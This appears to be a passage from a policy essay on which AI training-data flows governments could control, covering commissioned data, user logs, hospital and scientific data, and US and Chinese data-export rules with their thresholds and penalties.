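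Someone who steals a vendor's data once doesn't get later batches. If the vendor's yearly output keeps doubling, everything it has made so far will be only about half of its total in a year and a quarter in two years. This limits the damage for the leading labs, but a competitor a year or two behind could still get a lot out of the stolen data. An intruder who went unnoticed would also get each new batch. Passing all the data through one company makes the flow easy to control, but it also gives thieves a single target.

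### What users teach a model

AI developers themselves control another flow of data, which comes from people using their models. When a programmer accepts an AI agent's change, or rejects it and explains why, the developer can use the record to see where its model succeeds and fails. These records are hard to predict and go out of date as the model changes. Millions of people produce them, but they all pass through the developer's servers.

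Individual users have little bargaining power over this data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe an implicit exchange in which people get a free or cheap service and the company gets rights to their data through the terms of service. Large customers have more bargaining power. OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data by default, so a hospital or ministry that uses an AI agent can keep the record of the agent's mistakes or trade it for something. guywj suggests that governments trade theirs.

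Privacy regulators can also intervene. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The service returned about four weeks later with changes that included a form for objecting to the use of one's data for training. Italy couldn't undo earlier training, but it changed the terms for new conversations.

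A developer that publishes its weights receives no record of what people do with the model on their own computers. Chinese labs that publish most of their models therefore give up some of this data. Labs can partly make up for the loss by buying other usage data. For example, vendors sold SenseTime other people's conversations with Claude.

### Measurements from hospitals, sensors and laboratories

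Governments tend to think first of hospital records, and guywj discusses England's National Health Service (NHS), which produces new records every day on a large population. No American company could recreate these records domestically, because the United States has no such service. But old records stay useful, and a developer might gain so much from one bulk training run that it wouldn't need updates for years. guywj therefore recommends that developers use only NHS computers to train on the records, under a continuing contract, much as outside researchers already work in trusted research environments.

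Other measurements fail on different conditions:

| Source | Does old data lose its value? | Who produces it? | Is there one gate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS patient records | Slowly | One national health service | Possibly, if the NHS unites its records |
| Readings from factory machines | Often | Thousands of firms | No |
| Protein Data Bank | Very slowly | Laboratories around the world | One archive, open to everyone |
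| Unpublished and failed experiments | Slowly | Thousands of research groups | No |

AlphaFold learned from protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, so the archive has been far more useful to AI than most data that a government could restrict. But scientists contributed partly because the archive was open, and a country that tried to build a closed one would probably get fewer contributions. guywj sees a general conflict between how useful scientific data is and how well one country can control it.

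### Which flows could teach a dangerous skill

Most commissioned work improves models at tasks such as legal drafting, spreadsheets and ordinary programming. Restricting it would mainly affect the quality of commercial products, although a model that is better at general reasoning may also reason better about weapons. Environments that train models to break into computer systems or plan biology experiments are more worrying. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, raised this concern, but its investigation didn't establish that the reported sales to Chinese labs included any such environments. ChinaTalk also cautioned, according to EconoTimes, that coding work doesn't necessarily make a model good at cyberattacks. A regulator could require approval for the few worrying kinds of order and leave the rest of the market alone.

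Experts may also supply knowledge that nobody has written down. A virologist who corrects a model's laboratory plan might explain why a step usually fails, which textbooks often leave out. A crawler can't collect unwritten knowledge, so the developer can get it only if the virologist agrees to the job.

Users' conversations mostly affect a model's commercial quality. Some are also useful for safety, because failed attempts to misuse a model show the developer what its safeguards need to catch.

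Ukraine's videos are made for military use, and a model trained on them may help kill people. But the videos lose much of their military value as they age, whereas measurements of how mutations affect a particular virus stay true for as long as the virus or a copy of it exists. If virologists stop producing such measurements, they will prevent new hazards, but the existing measurements will remain just as dangerous.

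### What governments stop at the border

The main American rule on data exports concerns personal information. The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive personal data took effect on April 8, 2025, and covers transfers to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and to companies and people tied to them. It applies once a deal, or several deals between the same parties within 12 months, exceeds these amounts:

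| Data about Americans | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other molecular data, such as protein measurements | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face or voice prints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | 100,000 people |

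The rule still covers data that has been encrypted or stripped of names. Above the thresholds, American companies may not sell the data to the listed countries. They may give a vendor or employee from those countries access to most of these kinds of data, but only under federal security requirements. When they sell to a buyer elsewhere, the contract must forbid resale to the listed countries, and they must report any violation within 14 days of learning of it. The resale ban directly addresses nonrivalry, because a buyer in Singapore could otherwise keep its copy and sell another to Beijing.

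The rule can also apply to trained models. In one of its examples, a company trains a chatbot on bulk health records, and users can get the chatbot to repeat them. If the company knowingly sells access to the chatbot to a buyer tied to a listed country, that counts as selling the records.

Civil penalties can reach the greater of about $370,000 or twice the value of the deal, and a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. The department said it would enforce the rule leniently until July 8, 2025, for companies trying in good faith to comply. Audit and due-diligence duties took effect in October. The department appears to have announced no penalties in 2025, so there is little evidence yet of how well the rule works. The National Institutes of Health acted faster in its own field, barring institutions in the same six countries from its controlled-access databases in April 2025.

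The rule does little to limit dangerous AI abilities. Its definition of human molecular data excludes pathogen-specific data, even in a human dataset. Programming tasks and experts' corrections usually contain no sensitive personal data, so Mercor can sell them to Alibaba without approaching a threshold.

China's rule is broader in one respect, because it applies whatever the destination. Under provisions that the Cyberspace Administration of China issued in March 2024, most companies need a government security assessment before they send abroad the personal information of more than a million people in a year, or sensitive information about more than 10,000. Smaller transfers may need only a standard contract or a certificate, and the smallest need neither. Companies also need an assessment to export any amount of "important data," a category for information that could endanger national security,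 the economy or public health if it leaked. Officials can add industrial or biological measurements to that category without showing that the measurements identify anyone, but a company may treat its data as ordinary until the authorities notify it that the data is important or publish a list that includes it.
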